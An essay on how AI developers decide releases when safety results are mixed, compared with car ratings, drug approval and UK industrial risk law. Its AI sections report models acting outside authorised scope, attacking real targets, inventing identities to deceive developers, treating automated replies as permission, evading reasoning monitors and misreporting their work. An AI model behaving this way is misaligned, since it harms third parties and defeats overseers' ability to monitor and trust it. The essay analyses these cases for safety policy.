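A bar set early may cover the wrong danger. Painter recalls that some early company policies referred to autonomous replication, in which an AI system spreads across the internet and pays for its own computing through fraud. He later worried more about systems that automate AI research, because their abilities could then grow at a rate that is hard to predict. He thinks the initial policies left out this danger. A company could have met every one of its original bars without testing for it.

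Tests can also become too easy. METR designed research tasks that take human experts eight hours, but models soon did about as well as the experts did in their first two hours. Painter concluded in 2025 that developers would find it harder and harder to show that a model lacked a dangerous ability by pointing to tasks it failed. Graded scores from the same tests would not solve this problem, though people who can weigh other evidence, such as reports of real incidents, may notice it sooner.

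However, companies that can update their bars can also weaken one that a model is about to miss. Anthropic's change to its pause pledge shows that a company can withdraw even a prominent commitment. But when a company rewrites a published bar, critics can compare the two versions, which they can't do when the company relies on an unstated judgement.

Painter describes one way to discourage exceptions. Under an early proposal for company policies, a developer could continue past its own threshold if it believed that AI risk was already intolerably high and that stopping would make matters worse. It would then have to notify the authorities, call for government intervention, and tell its staff and the public that the danger was no longer hypothetical. A company that only wanted to meet a launch date would presumably hesitate to make such an announcement. Painter says the details still need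 work, including what would count as calling for intervention.

### Rewards other than release

Developers and regulators can keep a fixed bar for release and still reward partial progress in other ways, just as a school can credit a teacher for raising a pupil's score from 40 to 55 while still requiring the pupil to score 60 to pass.

A government could reward partial progress with grants to companies whose safeguards improve, or a developer's managers could give the successful team more staff and computing power. This would help companies that are too far below the release threshold for it to motivate them. The funder should pay for progress on difficult problems, because paying the same amount for every point on the safety score would favour the easiest measures.

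The Future of Life Institute's index already rewards companies' partial improvements with better published grades, which don't affect whether they may release a model. Such grades can also encourage developers that have passed the bar to go further. The Carnegie Endowment primer predicts that companies will compete on safeguards if they need strong ones to release powerful models, and a public ranking could extend that competition beyond the minimum.

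Suppose an outside body normally re-tests a model after twelve weeks, but after four if the developer can show that it has closed half the gap to the bar. If the bar is 80, a developer that raises its model's score from 60 to 70 would get a re-test eight weeks sooner, but the model would still need 80 to pass. The testers would have to use new questions and limit the number of attempts.

All of these rewards can draw effort away from unmeasured work, as Holmstrom and Milgrom would predict, so they should be modest. Their main advantage is that a misleading score does less harm. If it earns a company a grant or an early test, it wastes money or time but doesn't expose users to an unsafe model. A restricted release lacks this advantage because it exposes some people to the model. But a large company may not care much about a grant or a better grade when a release is worth billions of dollars.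 Such rewards are likely to have more influence on small developers, and on teams competing for staff and computing power inside large companies.

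## Release decisions taken on mixed results

Developers have already had to decide whether to release AI systems when some test results were good and others worrying. Four such decisions by OpenAI and Anthropic became public between April 2025 and September 2026. OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o and withdrew it within days. Anthropic gave only limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, then released related models more widely. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with its strongest hacking functions restricted, but withheld the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra.

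### GPT-4o: good scores and a vague doubt

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks. At the time, the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Tests for deception and invented facts were used more to track progress. No pre-release test measured sycophancy, so the update had no sycophancy threshold to meet.

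OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But some of the experts who try out each model before launch thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, mainly in tone and style. They did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI considered withholding the update because of these subjective doubts alone, but launched it because users had responded well.

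The approval rating was weaker evidence than it seemed, because people often like flattery. The flattery that bothered the experts may have raised the rating that outweighed their doubts. Giving the experts' opinion somewhat more weight in an average might not have helped, since a more flattering model could have won even more approval.

Something similar seems to have happened in training. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, each with its own weight, so the total reward is a composite score. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

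OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and staff changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. They could do this because the model ran on OpenAI's own computers.

OpenAI then promised to treat deception, invented facts, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch. It also committed to act on rough measurements or expert judgement, even when user trials looked good. But it did not specify how serious a doubt must be to count, or whether the experts who raise it can block the launch themselves.

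### Claude Mythos Preview: limited access first

A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network, an impressive and alarming result. Anthropic's release policy no longer had a threshold for hacking, so the model had not formally crossed one, but the company still limited access to it.

Other developers adopted similar arrangements. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary by the analyst firm Futurum Group written after Astra's launch, lists Anthropic's Glasswing programme alongside OpenAI's Daybreak and a Google scheme for vetted defenders. Each gives trusted organisations hacking abilities that the public cannot get. As a result, the models that businesses can buy off the shelf are deliberately a step behind what the developers know their models can do.

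Anthropic later released related models more widely, including its Fable series. A newer version of Mythos Preview had finished AISI's simulated attack more often than the first version, so the case for wider access had to rest on better safeguards and on control over who could use which functions, not on reduced hacking ability. For example, Mythos 5.1's biology functions had a separate access programme, which the US government helped to write, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026).

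A period of limited access can also reduce danger without any change to the model. If trusted organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in their software, attackers will find fewer flaws when they get a similar model. But the benefit depends on how many flaws those organisations fix, which tests of the model do not measure.

Limited access did not prevent incidents during testing. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine hacking evaluation in July 2026 in which AI agents acted against real people and organisations without permission. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some of their safety filters. It found 19 such actions in 122 runs of two exercises, according to extracts published by the software developer Simon Willison. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 created an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to win over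 the maintainer of a real software project as part of an attack. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

### GPT-6 Astra: safer on some tests, worse on others

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, the first of its models to do so. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, but the company was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In another assessment, it devised an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file.

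OpenAI then had to judge whether the safeguards were sufficient. It had to consider both people who might misuse Astra and the possibility that Astra would attack something without being asked. Comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol gave mixed results on the second danger:

| Measure | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to break into surrounding systems instead of solving a difficult task | OpenAI | 56% of tests | 0% |
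| Flags for more serious misbehaviour in 54,000 simulated coding tasks | OpenAI | Baseline | About half as many |
| Completed an attack on software outside the permitted scope | AISI | 6.3% of runs | 29.2% |
| Ability to control its own written reasoning, which monitors read | OpenAI | Baseline | Greater |

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48% instead of 56% for GPT-5.6 Sol on what seems to be the first of these tests. Both sources give 0% for Astra.

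AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test involving supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker hides harmful code in software that other people then install. The testers gave the model a hacking exercise and had other AI models simulate everything around it. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block such attacks, were off because AISI wanted to see what the model would attempt without them.

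The percentages come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5, an older model, never completed such an attack. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. It occasionally attacked other systems even when AISI rewrote the instructions to permit attacks only on the listed local ones. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

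Astra completed out-of-scope supply-chain attacks more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, and such an attack could harm everyone who installs the software. Yet averaging the two tests that report percentages for both models would make Astra look much safer, with a failure rate of about 15% compared with 31% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Astra's public version has the filters on, so customers would not face the 29.2% rate. If a filter stopped 90% of these attacks (a hypothetical figure), Astra would complete an attack in 2.9% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 0.6%. Astra's filter would have to stop about 98% to match that 0.6%. A model that attempts more attacks therefore needs a better filter to be equally safe. AISI also cautions that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

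The change in Astra's written reasoning makes the other results harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Fewer flags could therefore mean that Astra misbehaves less, reveals less, or both. OpenAI notes that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which testers told the model to evade.

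Transformer called the overall picture worrying, partly because Astra is good at recognising tests and might behave well only to pass them. A post on the forum LessWrong, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, objected to drawing broad conclusions about a model's alignment from tests on everyday tasks. The objection is reasonable because a model can behave well in thousands of coding tasks and still do something dangerous in an unusual situation.

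OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It started with a limited set of organisations in the Daybreak programme and planned to add paying ChatGPT customers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the strongest hacking functions for a small group of testers and planned to extend them later to more people doing defensive work. It also added monitors that stop the model if it seems to be acting without authorisation, and warned that they would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

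AISI tested Astra before the release but published its post 25 days afterward. OpenAI probably knew of the findings when it decided to release the model, because the table of contents of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a section on AISI's alignment tests.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: more persistent and less reliable

On 28 September, the day AISI published its post, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for how it reported its work to the user. The model did better than earlier ones on "laziness", or giving up too easily when a task becomes difficult.

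Jain called this a trade-off. Suppose a user asks an agent to compile sales figures, and one of the files is locked. A lazy agent stops there, while a persistent one may copy the figures from an email, but may also use a colleague's password that it found in a document. Training that rewards finished tasks can encourage both workarounds. An agent that tries to appear successful may also fail to report that it used the password.

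In an invented example, the previous model might have scored 70 for persistence, 90 for staying within scope and 90 for honest reporting, and the new one 85, 84 and 86. The average would rise from 83.3 to 85 even though two of the three scores fell. If scope and reporting each had a minimum score of 88, the new model would fail both. OpenAI's decision resembles a rule with separate minimums, because better persistence did not make up for the other two results.

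An agent can partly avoid this trade-off by asking the user what to do. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes OpenAI's later guide for the model. The guide suggests telling Astra to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and keep working, but to check with the user before doing anything irreversible or when the scope changes substantially. Asking works only if someone gives a considered answer. In AISI's simulation, Astra asked for permission and then treated an automatic reply as approval.

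OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. By then it had cut off its most capable models' internet access and resumed training them after a brief pause, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

The new model's results were also mixed. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes the model's system card, in which OpenAI reports that it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. It was also less resistant to jailbreaks at first, so OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests it refuses. In some tests, it was better than its predecessor at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

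OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for two reasons, one of which was poor reporting. It later released GPT-6.2 Astra, even though that model's reporting was worse than GPT-6 Astra's in at least one respect. The decisions may be consistent, because GPT-6.2 Astra's reporting could be much better than GPT-6.1 Astra's and still slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra's. Or OpenAI may have accepted in November a level of reporting that it had rejected in September.

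### Scores that outsiders never saw

OpenAI could settle this question by publishing the scores of all three models alongside the release threshold. It has released a system card for a sibling model, GPT-6.1 Terra, but the recent cards on its *Deployment safety* page do not include one for GPT-6.1 Astra. The size of Astra's shortfall is also uncertain. Jain's "didn't quite" suggests that Astra narrowly missed the threshold, but Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that the model scored poorly on alignment tests and was more prone to deception than previous models.

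The same gap makes it hard to compare the four decisions. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite AISI's result and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for exceeding its scope. Both decisions could be correct applications of one standard, or they could reflect a change in attitude after the summer's incidents. Without the thresholds, nobody outside the company can tell how much partial progress counted in either decision.

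The outcomes don't help much either. The fault in the GPT-4o update became obvious in a weekend because millions of people used it. But someone who misused Astra for hacking might never be discovered, so the absence of known disasters is weak evidence that the safeguards were sufficient. Nobody can know what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done if OpenAI had released it.

Four cases also cannot show how often companies let good results outweigh bad ones. Three of them concern OpenAI, and much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. If a developer quietly shelves a model, or releases one with a poor result that it never publishes, the case doesn't become public.

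### Whether a company should decide alone

Jackson thinks that OpenAI was probably right to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra but should not have been the one to decide. He distrusts the company because it had repeatedly failed to keep its models from attacking outside organisations, and because it apparently took weeks to inform Australian officials after its agents had accessed government medical data. It also had a financial motive to release the model, since some users responded to the delay by promising to switch to Anthropic. He adds that even if OpenAI continues to behave responsibly, its competitors may not. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

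Some people close to the industry reject this. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, has said that the companies themselves should manage any safety risks, according to CBS News. A developer does know its model best, and it can act quickly, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the GPT-4o update. But that knowledge is of limited use if the people who decide have a strong reason to discount it. OpenAI had experts who sensed that something was wrong with the update, and it overruled them because users liked the product.

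A more serious objection is that governments may decide for reasons other than safety. According to the blog post on Astra mentioned above, the US commerce secretary said in September that "we trust Anthropic". Two days later, the Pentagon insisted that the company was still a "supply chain risk", a label it had received after refusing to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. An official who can block a release could use that power to punish a company for such a refusal. This is a reason to give the decision to an independent body with published criteria, but hardly a reason to leave it with the seller.

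Outside testers can already influence a release without having the power to stop it. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), from SecureBio, a group that studies biological risks, describes tests of several versions of the model from 26 October. With the external filters off, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading screening, although earlier models had refused them. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied a corrected version that refused every request on the same test. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so customers were probably never exposed to the fault. But without the outside test, the model might have been released with one layer of protection missing.

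SecureBio could only report its findings, which OpenAI was free to ignore. The testers delivered their final report 18 days after receiving access, and OpenAI released the model four days later. That was enough time to repair one known fault, but a good result on the same questions does not show that the model would refuse differently worded ones.

### What a restricted release can limit

Evidence too weak for a general release may be good enough for a release to a small group of known users. This is the main way developers have partially deployed systems whose safety was only partly assured.

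Restricting a release to vetted users reduces misuse more than it reduces accidents. To use invented figures, suppose a general release would reach 10 million people, of whom one in 1,000 is malicious, while a restricted release would reach 10,000 vetted people, of whom one in 100,000 is malicious. If each user has the same chance of an accident, the restricted release causes one-thousandth as many accidents. But the expected number of malicious users falls from 10,000 to 0.1, a factor of 100,000, because there are fewer users and each is less likely to be malicious.

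A developer can also restrict what a model can do instead of who can use it. OpenAI did both with Astra by giving the general public a version without the advanced hacking functions. If the public version is the same model with stricter refusals and filters, someone who gets past them may recover much of the restricted ability. Restricting who has the model at all avoids this weakness, though a trusted user could still share access or have an account stolen.

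Vetting users does little to prevent a model from acting on its own. Mythos 5 acted against real people while AISI was testing it, and a government testing institute is about as trustworthy as a user can be. Isolation and monitoring matter more for this danger than who the user is. AISI thinks both may be needed for Astra, but warns that they could become less reliable as models get better at escaping isolation and harder to oversee.

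Even a very small release may be too large if one failure could be catastrophic. Reducing the number of users by a factor of 1,000 makes an accident less likely but no less severe. Restriction also delays people who would use the model for defence. After AISI published its hacking results for the two Astra models in December, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments, Help Net Security reported. Organisations outside the access programmes have to prepare without the strongest tools.

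### How access widens

A restricted release is easier to defend if the developer learns something from it before giving more people access. Developers do not always seem to plan for this. In June 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners because the US government had asked it to. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) announced both this restriction and a plan to make the models generally available "in the coming weeks". Astra reached paying ChatGPT customers within days of reaching the first organisations.

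A developer that announces the wider release in advance can still cancel it if something goes badly wrong. But the announcement reverses the burden of proof, because the release no longer depends on good results and will go ahead unless someone finds a problem in time.

A few weeks of trial use without a serious failure are also weaker evidence of safety than they seem. Suppose trusted users give a model 3,000 varied tasks and see no serious failure. By the 3/n rule, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, 10 million similar tasks from the general public would produce about 10,000 serious failures. And because trusted users rarely try to misuse a model, the trial provides almost no evidence of how well the model's safeguards would resist people who do.

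Developers may also widen access for commercial reasons, such as a competitor launching a similar model or customers complaining about the restrictions. Before the launch, OpenAI wrote that it expected Astra's safeguards to create more friction than it ultimately intended, and that it would adjust them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Some adjustment is sensible, since filters shouldn't block legitimate work. But each relaxation changes the system that was originally tested, so the developer needs to retest the safeguards after loosening them.

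Developers can also tighten access, although this cannot undo what people have already done with a model. OpenAI planned to let GPT-6.2 Astra refuse fewer hacking requests only for a smaller group that it had approved separately, under a programme called Daybreak Red.

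## How car ratings, drug approval and industrial safety law treat partial results

Carmakers, drug companies and factory operators also present mixed safety results, but the rules for weighing those results are mostly public. Europe's car testers, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), all combine graded evidence with minimum requirements. They give partial progress some weight, mainly in cases they specify beforehand.

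### A car that missed its fifth star by two points

The European New Car Assessment Programme, or Euro NCAP, is an independent body that tests new cars and awards them up to five stars. Under Euro NCAP's *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026), testers give a car a score out of 100 in each of four stages. Safe Driving covers features such as driver monitoring, Crash Avoidance covers automatic braking and lane keeping, Crash Protection covers how well the car shields people in a collision, and Post-Crash Safety covers rescue. The testers work out the stars in four steps:

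1. They add up the points in each stage and round down, so 79.879 becomes 79.
2. They find the highest star level whose minimum the car meets in every stage. Euro NCAP calls this the "worst score principle".
3. If the car narrowly misses a higher level, up to 5 surplus points from one stage can make up a shortfall in the stage next to it. This applies only to the first three stages, and a surplus can count only once.
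4. They apply further limits, called backstops. For example, a car whose protection for a dummy's head or chest rates red, the worst colour, gets at most four stars.

In September 2026, Euro NCAP (2026) published results for the CUPRA Raval, a small electric car. The Raval earned four stars with its standard equipment and five with an optional Safety Pack:

| Stage | Minimum for four stars in 2026 | Minimum for five stars in 2026 | Raval, standard | Raval with Safety Pack |
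|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Driving | 50 | 60 | 58 | 72 |
| Crash Avoidance | 60 | 70 | 66 | 77 |
| Crash Protection | 70 | 80 | 91 | 91 |
| Post-Crash Safety | 70 | 80 | 95 | 95 |

The standard Raval misses two of the five-star minimums. Its Crash Protection score is 11 points above the minimum, which is enough to offset the 4 points it lacks in Crash Avoidance. But a shortfall in Safe Driving can be offset only by surplus points from Crash Avoidance, and the car has none there. If this reading of the rule is right, the Raval loses its fifth star because it is 2 points short in Safe Driving.

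A weighted average would have hidden this weakness. Euro NCAP calculates one, giving half the weight to Crash Protection, but uses it only to choose the best cars of the year. The standard Raval averages 79.8, more than the 74 a car would average if it exactly met every five-star minimum.

Under its previous protocol, Euro NCAP gave the BMW 2 Series Gran Coupé four stars and the Kia EV5 five, although the BMW equalled or beat the Kia in three of the four areas. The BMW scored 78% for protecting adults, below the 80% required for five stars.

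A car can narrowly miss the minimum score for a star rating in one stage and still get that rating. The Nissan Leaf scored 59, 58, 78 and 85 in the four stages, according to Ta Nea's *EuroNCAP* (2026), a Greek news report. Its 58 for Crash Avoidance is below the four-star minimum of 60, but it still received four stars, probably because it borrowed 2 points from a neighbouring stage. This is partial credit in the strict sense, but borrowing is limited to 5 points, so a car with 40 for Crash Avoidance could not get four stars however well it did elsewhere.

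Euro NCAP introduced this compensation mainly to make ratings more stable, because a tiny difference in one test could otherwise change a car's star rating. It also reasons that neighbouring stages partly address the same crashes. OpenAI uses similar reasoning when it lets strong isolation make up for weaker monitoring, but it has published no equivalent of the 5-point limit.

Some points also depend on a minimum score in another test. A car can earn points for braking automatically in frontal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists only if it earns at least 10 of the 20 points for protecting them on impact. An AI developer could similarly give no credit for a content filter until the model itself resists simple attacks.

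Euro NCAP can withhold a rating if a car's safety systems annoy drivers too much, for instance with false alarms or aggressive steering corrections. Drivers may switch off an annoying system and lose its protection. Testing chatbots for needless refusals is similar, because those refusals can drive people to a less careful product.

### Repairs, options and the right to sell a car

Manufacturers can repair a fault and have the car tested again. Automotive World's *Euro NCAP highlights safety flaws in new models* describes two attempts from 2025. Ford improved the restraints for rear passengers in its Tourneo Courier, and the rating rose from three stars to four. Chery tried to fix a side airbag in its Tiggo 7 that had not opened correctly, but the airbag came loose from its mounting in the retest, and the car received four stars instead of five. A rule that gave credit for repairs before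 retesting would have rewarded Chery for a fix that didn't work.

Euro NCAP gave the Raval two ratings. A base rating covers only equipment that is standard on every version sold in Europe. To get a second rating, a manufacturer must sell the safety pack as a separate option and fit it to a minimum share of cars. An AI developer could likewise publish one result for the model that every customer gets and another for the model with optional protections. This would be useful because the same model can behave very differently with and without its filters.

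Euro NCAP also announces well in advance when it will raise its minimum scores. Five stars will require 70 for Safe Driving and 80 for Crash Avoidance in 2027, and later 80 in every stage. With the same scores, the standard Raval would get only three stars in 2027. The early notice gives manufacturers time to prepare, and nobody can plausibly accuse the testers of choosing the new minimums to suit a particular car.

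However, the stars do not determine whether a manufacturer may sell a car. The car needs type approval, for which an authority checks that the design meets every legal requirement. *Euro NCAP* (2026), an article from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), calls the star rating voluntary and contrasts it with the law on systems that help drivers keep to speed limits, which have been compulsory for new types of car since 2022. Good crash protection cannot make up for leaving out a compulsory system. But a car that meets the law can be sold with a very low rating, as the Renault Zoe was after Euro NCAP gave it no stars in 2021.

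A "Euro NCAP for AI" would therefore inform customers without stopping any release. The rating method could still be part of a release rule, but crash tests are a poor guide to misuse because every car faces the same barrier, whereas an attacker looks for the weakness a developer has left open.

### Trials that must succeed on every endpoint

Drug approval is closer to an AI release decision because a company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it. The evidence comes largely from trials with one or more primary endpoints, the outcomes that determine whether the trial has succeeded. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), the FDA's guidance for drug companies, explains how to handle several endpoints in one trial.

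Sometimes a drug must work on two or more endpoints to be worth using. For many years, the FDA generally expected a drug for Alzheimer's dementia to improve both patients' thinking and their daily lives, because a slightly better memory score may make no difference at home. A trial that succeeds on only one of these endpoints counts as a failure, though the company may still learn enough from the partial success to plan a better trial.

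This rule has a price. As a summary by the FDA explains, it makes a wrong conclusion that the drug works less likely, but may make it more likely that a trial misses a real benefit. Suppose a drug really works on every endpoint and the trial has a 90% chance of detecting each effect. If the results are independent, the chance of success on all of them is:

- 2 endpoints: 0.9² = 81%
- 5 endpoints: 0.9⁵ = 59%
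- 10 endpoints: 0.9¹⁰ = 35%

A developer with ten gates could therefore often reject a model that is safe enough. Excusing one or two failures would let more of these models pass, but also more dangerous ones. Collecting more evidence is a better remedy. In a drug trial with five endpoints, raising the chance of detecting each effect from 90% to 98% brings the chance of detecting all five back to about 90%. These figures assume the endpoints are independent. They are usually related, which gives a good drug a better chance of passing.

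In other trials, success on any one of several endpoints is enough. Hogan Lovells' *FDA explains how to use secondary endpoints in clinical trials*, a law firm's summary, stresses that the company must then plan in advance for the greater risk of a false success. If each of five independent tests has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a benefit, there is a 23% chance that at least one will.

The FDA can also judge each patient against several requirements at once. FDA's *Guidance Recap Podcast* gives the example of transplanted pancreatic cells for type 1 diabetes. A patient counts as a success only if long-term blood sugar returns to the normal range and episodes of dangerously low blood sugar stop. Separate success rates for the two requirements would not show how many patients met both. If 80% of patients meet each requirement, the share who meet both could be anywhere from 60% to 80%.

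The same method would suit some tests of chatbots. A reply to a suicidal person could count as a success only if it both withholds dangerous information and directs the person to help. A model that does each in 80% of its replies might do both in only 60%.

### When a minor outcome decides a combined result

A composite endpoint combines several outcomes, for example by counting every patient who has a heart attack, has a stroke or dies. More patients have at least one of these events than have any particular one, so a smaller trial can detect an effect. The FDA advises examining each component carefully, because the most common outcome may be the least serious.

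The DREAM trial, published in 2006, shows why. Researchers gave the drug rosiglitazone or a placebo to more than 5,000 people at high risk of diabetes. The composite endpoint was developing diabetes or dying:

| Outcome | Placebo | Rosiglitazone |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes or death (the composite) | 26.0% | 11.6% |
| Deaths | 33 people | 30 people |
| Heart failure (outside the composite) | 2 people | 14 people |

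The composite outcome, diabetes or death, fell by more than half, almost entirely because fewer people were diagnosed with diabetes. The number of deaths hardly changed, and more people on the drug developed heart failure, which the composite did not include. Preventing diabetes is valuable, but someone who read only that the drug had greatly reduced "diabetes or death" could easily have believed that it saved lives.

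A count of an AI model's unsafe answers can mislead in the same way if most of those answers are only mildly offensive. A developer should therefore publish the result for each component, as is normal for drug trials, even if its score weights failures by severity.

### Approval before anyone has confirmed the benefit

Since 1992, the FDA has been able to approve some drugs for serious conditions early. Under accelerated approval, a company shows that its drug improves a substitute measure that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For instance, the FDA might approve a cancer drug because it shrinks tumours, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. The company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trials fail to do so.

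In February 2011, the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a hormone injection for pregnant women who had already had a premature baby. In the main trial, 37% of the women who received the hormone gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those on a placebo. The FDA accepted this reduction in early births as a substitute for the outcome that mattered most, whether more babies would survive in good health.

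The confirmatory trial, with about 1,700 women, found no benefit. Among women who received the drug, 11.0% gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% on the placebo, and their babies were no less likely to die or have serious complications. The company announced these results in 2019, but the FDA did not withdraw its approval until April 2023, 12 years after granting it.

Makena is an extreme case, but delays are common. In 2022, the inspector general of the US health department counted 104 accelerated approvals whose confirmatory trials were incomplete. For 35 of them, at least one trial had passed its original completion date.

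Many drugs also fail to show a benefit to patients. In a 2024 paper in the medical journal JAMA, researchers from Harvard Medical School examined 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown that patients lived longer or better in only 20 cases (43%). The FDA had still converted 29 (63%) to regular approval, sometimes because of another substitute measure such as slower tumour growth. It had withdrawn 10, and the other 7 were unresolved. The 26 drug approvals without a demonstrated benefit to patients were not all proven failures, since some drugs had improved a substitute measure or had no final result.

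To receive accelerated approval, a drug must show convincing evidence of an effect on a substitute measure, though it may still be uncertain whether that effect will help patients. A drug that narrowly misses its target on that measure does not qualify. The closest AI equivalent to a drug approved this way is a model that meets its refusal threshold before anyone knows whether this will reduce harm in real use. A model that misses the threshold is like a cancer drug that fails to shrink tumours.

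The main lesson for AI is that a company has little reason to finish testing a product quickly once it is selling it. In December 2022, Congress responded by letting the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and by simplifying the process for withdrawing that approval. A restricted release of an AI model could have similar conditions, requiring monitoring from the first day and ending access if the developer doesn't produce the required results on time.

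The justification for early drug approval applies poorly to AI systems. A person with advanced cancer may reasonably accept an uncertain drug because waiting could be fatal. That person also bears most of the risk, whereas the people harmed by an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model. An ordinary confirmatory trial is also impossible for catastrophic misuse, because researchers could not give a dangerous model to a random group of criminals and measure the harm they caused.

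### Three zones of risk

British safety law deals more directly with risks to people who have not agreed to them. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sorts risks into three zones. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites where a major accident could happen, traces these zones to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations. HSE produced the first version of that document in 1988, on the recommendation of a public inquiry, because it believed people should have an accurate account of industrial risks.

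HSE later extended the approach to other industries in HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which came out in 2001. The boundaries are a person's risk of death in a year:

| Zone | Worker | Member of the public | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Tolerable if as low as reasonably practicable | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | Keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth |
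| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Maintain the precautions, usually without detailed work to find new ones |

HSE treats these numbers as guidelines. The legal duty to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable applies even in the lowest-risk zone.

Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues explain in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that risks in the middle zone are tolerable only if they are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Suppose a factory cuts its workers' yearly risk from 1 in 500 to 1 in 800. The risk has fallen by more than a third but is still unacceptable, so the improvement does not allow the factory to continue. If it cuts the risk from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 4,000, the work may continue, provided the factory has taken every other reasonable precaution.

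To use invented figures, suppose 100 workers each face a yearly risk of 1 in 2,000, and a new guard on a machine would halve it. Over 20 years, the expected number of deaths prevented is:

100 × (1/2,000 − 1/4,000) × 20 = 0.5

If society values preventing a death at £2 million, the guard is worth £1 million. Since the law requires action unless the cost is grossly disproportionate, the factory might have to buy the guard even if it cost £2 million. Good progress last year would not excuse it from doing so. Partial progress counts in the middle zone, but the factory also has to show that it can't reasonably do more.

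This test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed by a fall of rock in an unsupported passage. The Court of Appeal found for his widow because the Coal Board had not shown that making the passage safe would have cost grossly more than the risk justified. The burden of proof is still on the employer.

Britain's railways show how the test can lead to partial protection. After a collision at Clapham Junction killed 35 people in 1988, the official inquiry recommended a full automatic system to stop trains from passing red signals. In 1995, the government accepted advice that installing it across the whole network would cost too much for the number of lives it would save. In 1999, regulations enforced by HSE instead required a cheaper system that stops many trains in time but not the fastest ones. That October, before the railways had finished installing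 it, a train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove and collided with another, killing 31 people.

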